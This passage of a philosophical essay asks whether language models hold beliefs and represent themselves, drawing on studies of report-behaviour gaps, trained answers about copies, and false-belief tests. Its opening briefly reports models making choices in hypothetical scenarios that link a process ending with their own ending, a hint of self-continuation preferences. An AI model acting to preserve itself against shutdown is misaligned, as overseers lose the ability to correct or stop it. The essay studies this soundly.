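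The models made these choices in multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so we don't know whether they would act the same way in real ones. But the choices suggest that a model can represent itself in a way that affects what it chooses, by connecting "this process will end" with "I will end", much as Perry connected the torn sack with himself.

Hao and Ho used dialogues to train the same starting models on incompatible answers to whether a copy would be the same individual, and the models gave whichever answer they had been trained on. Their statements about themselves depended on the dialogues rather than on self-examination, so they don't demonstrate self-access. The dialogues also taught the models nothing about belief. The results are good evidence that an assistant's confident account of its own nature may only reflect what its developers' training suggested.

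### When reports and beliefs come apart

A model's reports can disagree with its behaviour. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares two ways of finding out what state a model is in: asking it for an estimate, and observing how it continues and revises. Telling smaller models how often something happens affected their estimates but not their continuations, while showing them a record of what had happened affected their continuations but not their estimates. Estimates and continuations were closer together in larger models. For example, Qwen3-32B's estimates also followed the record.

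Suppose a small model has read a long record of a coin that mostly landed heads. It then writes "heads" most of the time, but when asked, it estimates that the coin is fair. It seems to have learned something about the coin that it can't report. If we had instead told it that the coin usually lands heads, it would have repeated this when asked, but then written "heads" and "tails" about equally often. It would talk as though it believed the coin was biased but not act as though it did.

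Such a disagreement may not mean that the model's report is false. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates models' reports from the beliefs it infers from their decisions, because a later question may draw out information that the model didn't use when it decided. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its own state can disturb that state. The answer may then accurately describe the model's state when it answers, but not the earlier state that the evaluator wanted to know about.

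The model that writes "heads" but says the coin is fair is a problem for Mendelovici's account, on which people have a standing belief only if they are disposed to accept it as their own. A defender could say that the model has a habit rather than a belief. Someone whose light switch has moved may keep reaching for the old place while knowing where the new one is. This is a fair reply, but we can test it. If the model also bet on heads and advised someone else to do the same, it would be using the information too flexibly for a habit. The defender could still say that the model represents its belief but can't put it into words. Lindsey allows that introspection without verbal reports is possible. But this reply only protects the theory unless someone can say what that representation would do or where to look for it.

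We learn less from the model that generates the claim that the coin is biased but doesn't act on it. This case shows that fluent talk isn't enough for belief, which someone who thinks belief requires self-representation can accept. Their claim is that every believer must represent its own beliefs, so refuting it requires an example of a believer that doesn't.

Davidson's version is even harder to refute, because a counterexample would need to have ordinary beliefs but no concept of belief. The best candidates are the models in Trott and colleagues' sample that can answer questions about Paris consistently, if any can, among the 27 that showed no reliable sensitivity to what John knew. They would resemble three-year-olds who fail the Sally test but know where their ball is.

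A defender of Davidson has two good replies. A model that fails to follow John's beliefs may still have some idea that it could be wrong itself. And small models may not have beliefs about Paris, since Ren and colleagues found that they contradicted themselves more often than larger ones. Consistency and success with false-belief stories both tend to improve with size, as we would expect if having beliefs and understanding belief go together. But larger models are better at most things, so this is only weak support for Davidson.

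Researchers could separate these explanations by disabling the parts of a single capable model that it uses to distinguish a character's beliefs from reality, along with any that it uses to recognise its own mistakes. If its answers about Paris then became erratic while its other abilities stayed intact, there would be much better evidence for Davidson's view than there is now. If it still answered consistently, planned journeys accordingly and changed its answers in response to new evidence, Davidson's defenders would have to say that it could do all this without believing anything.
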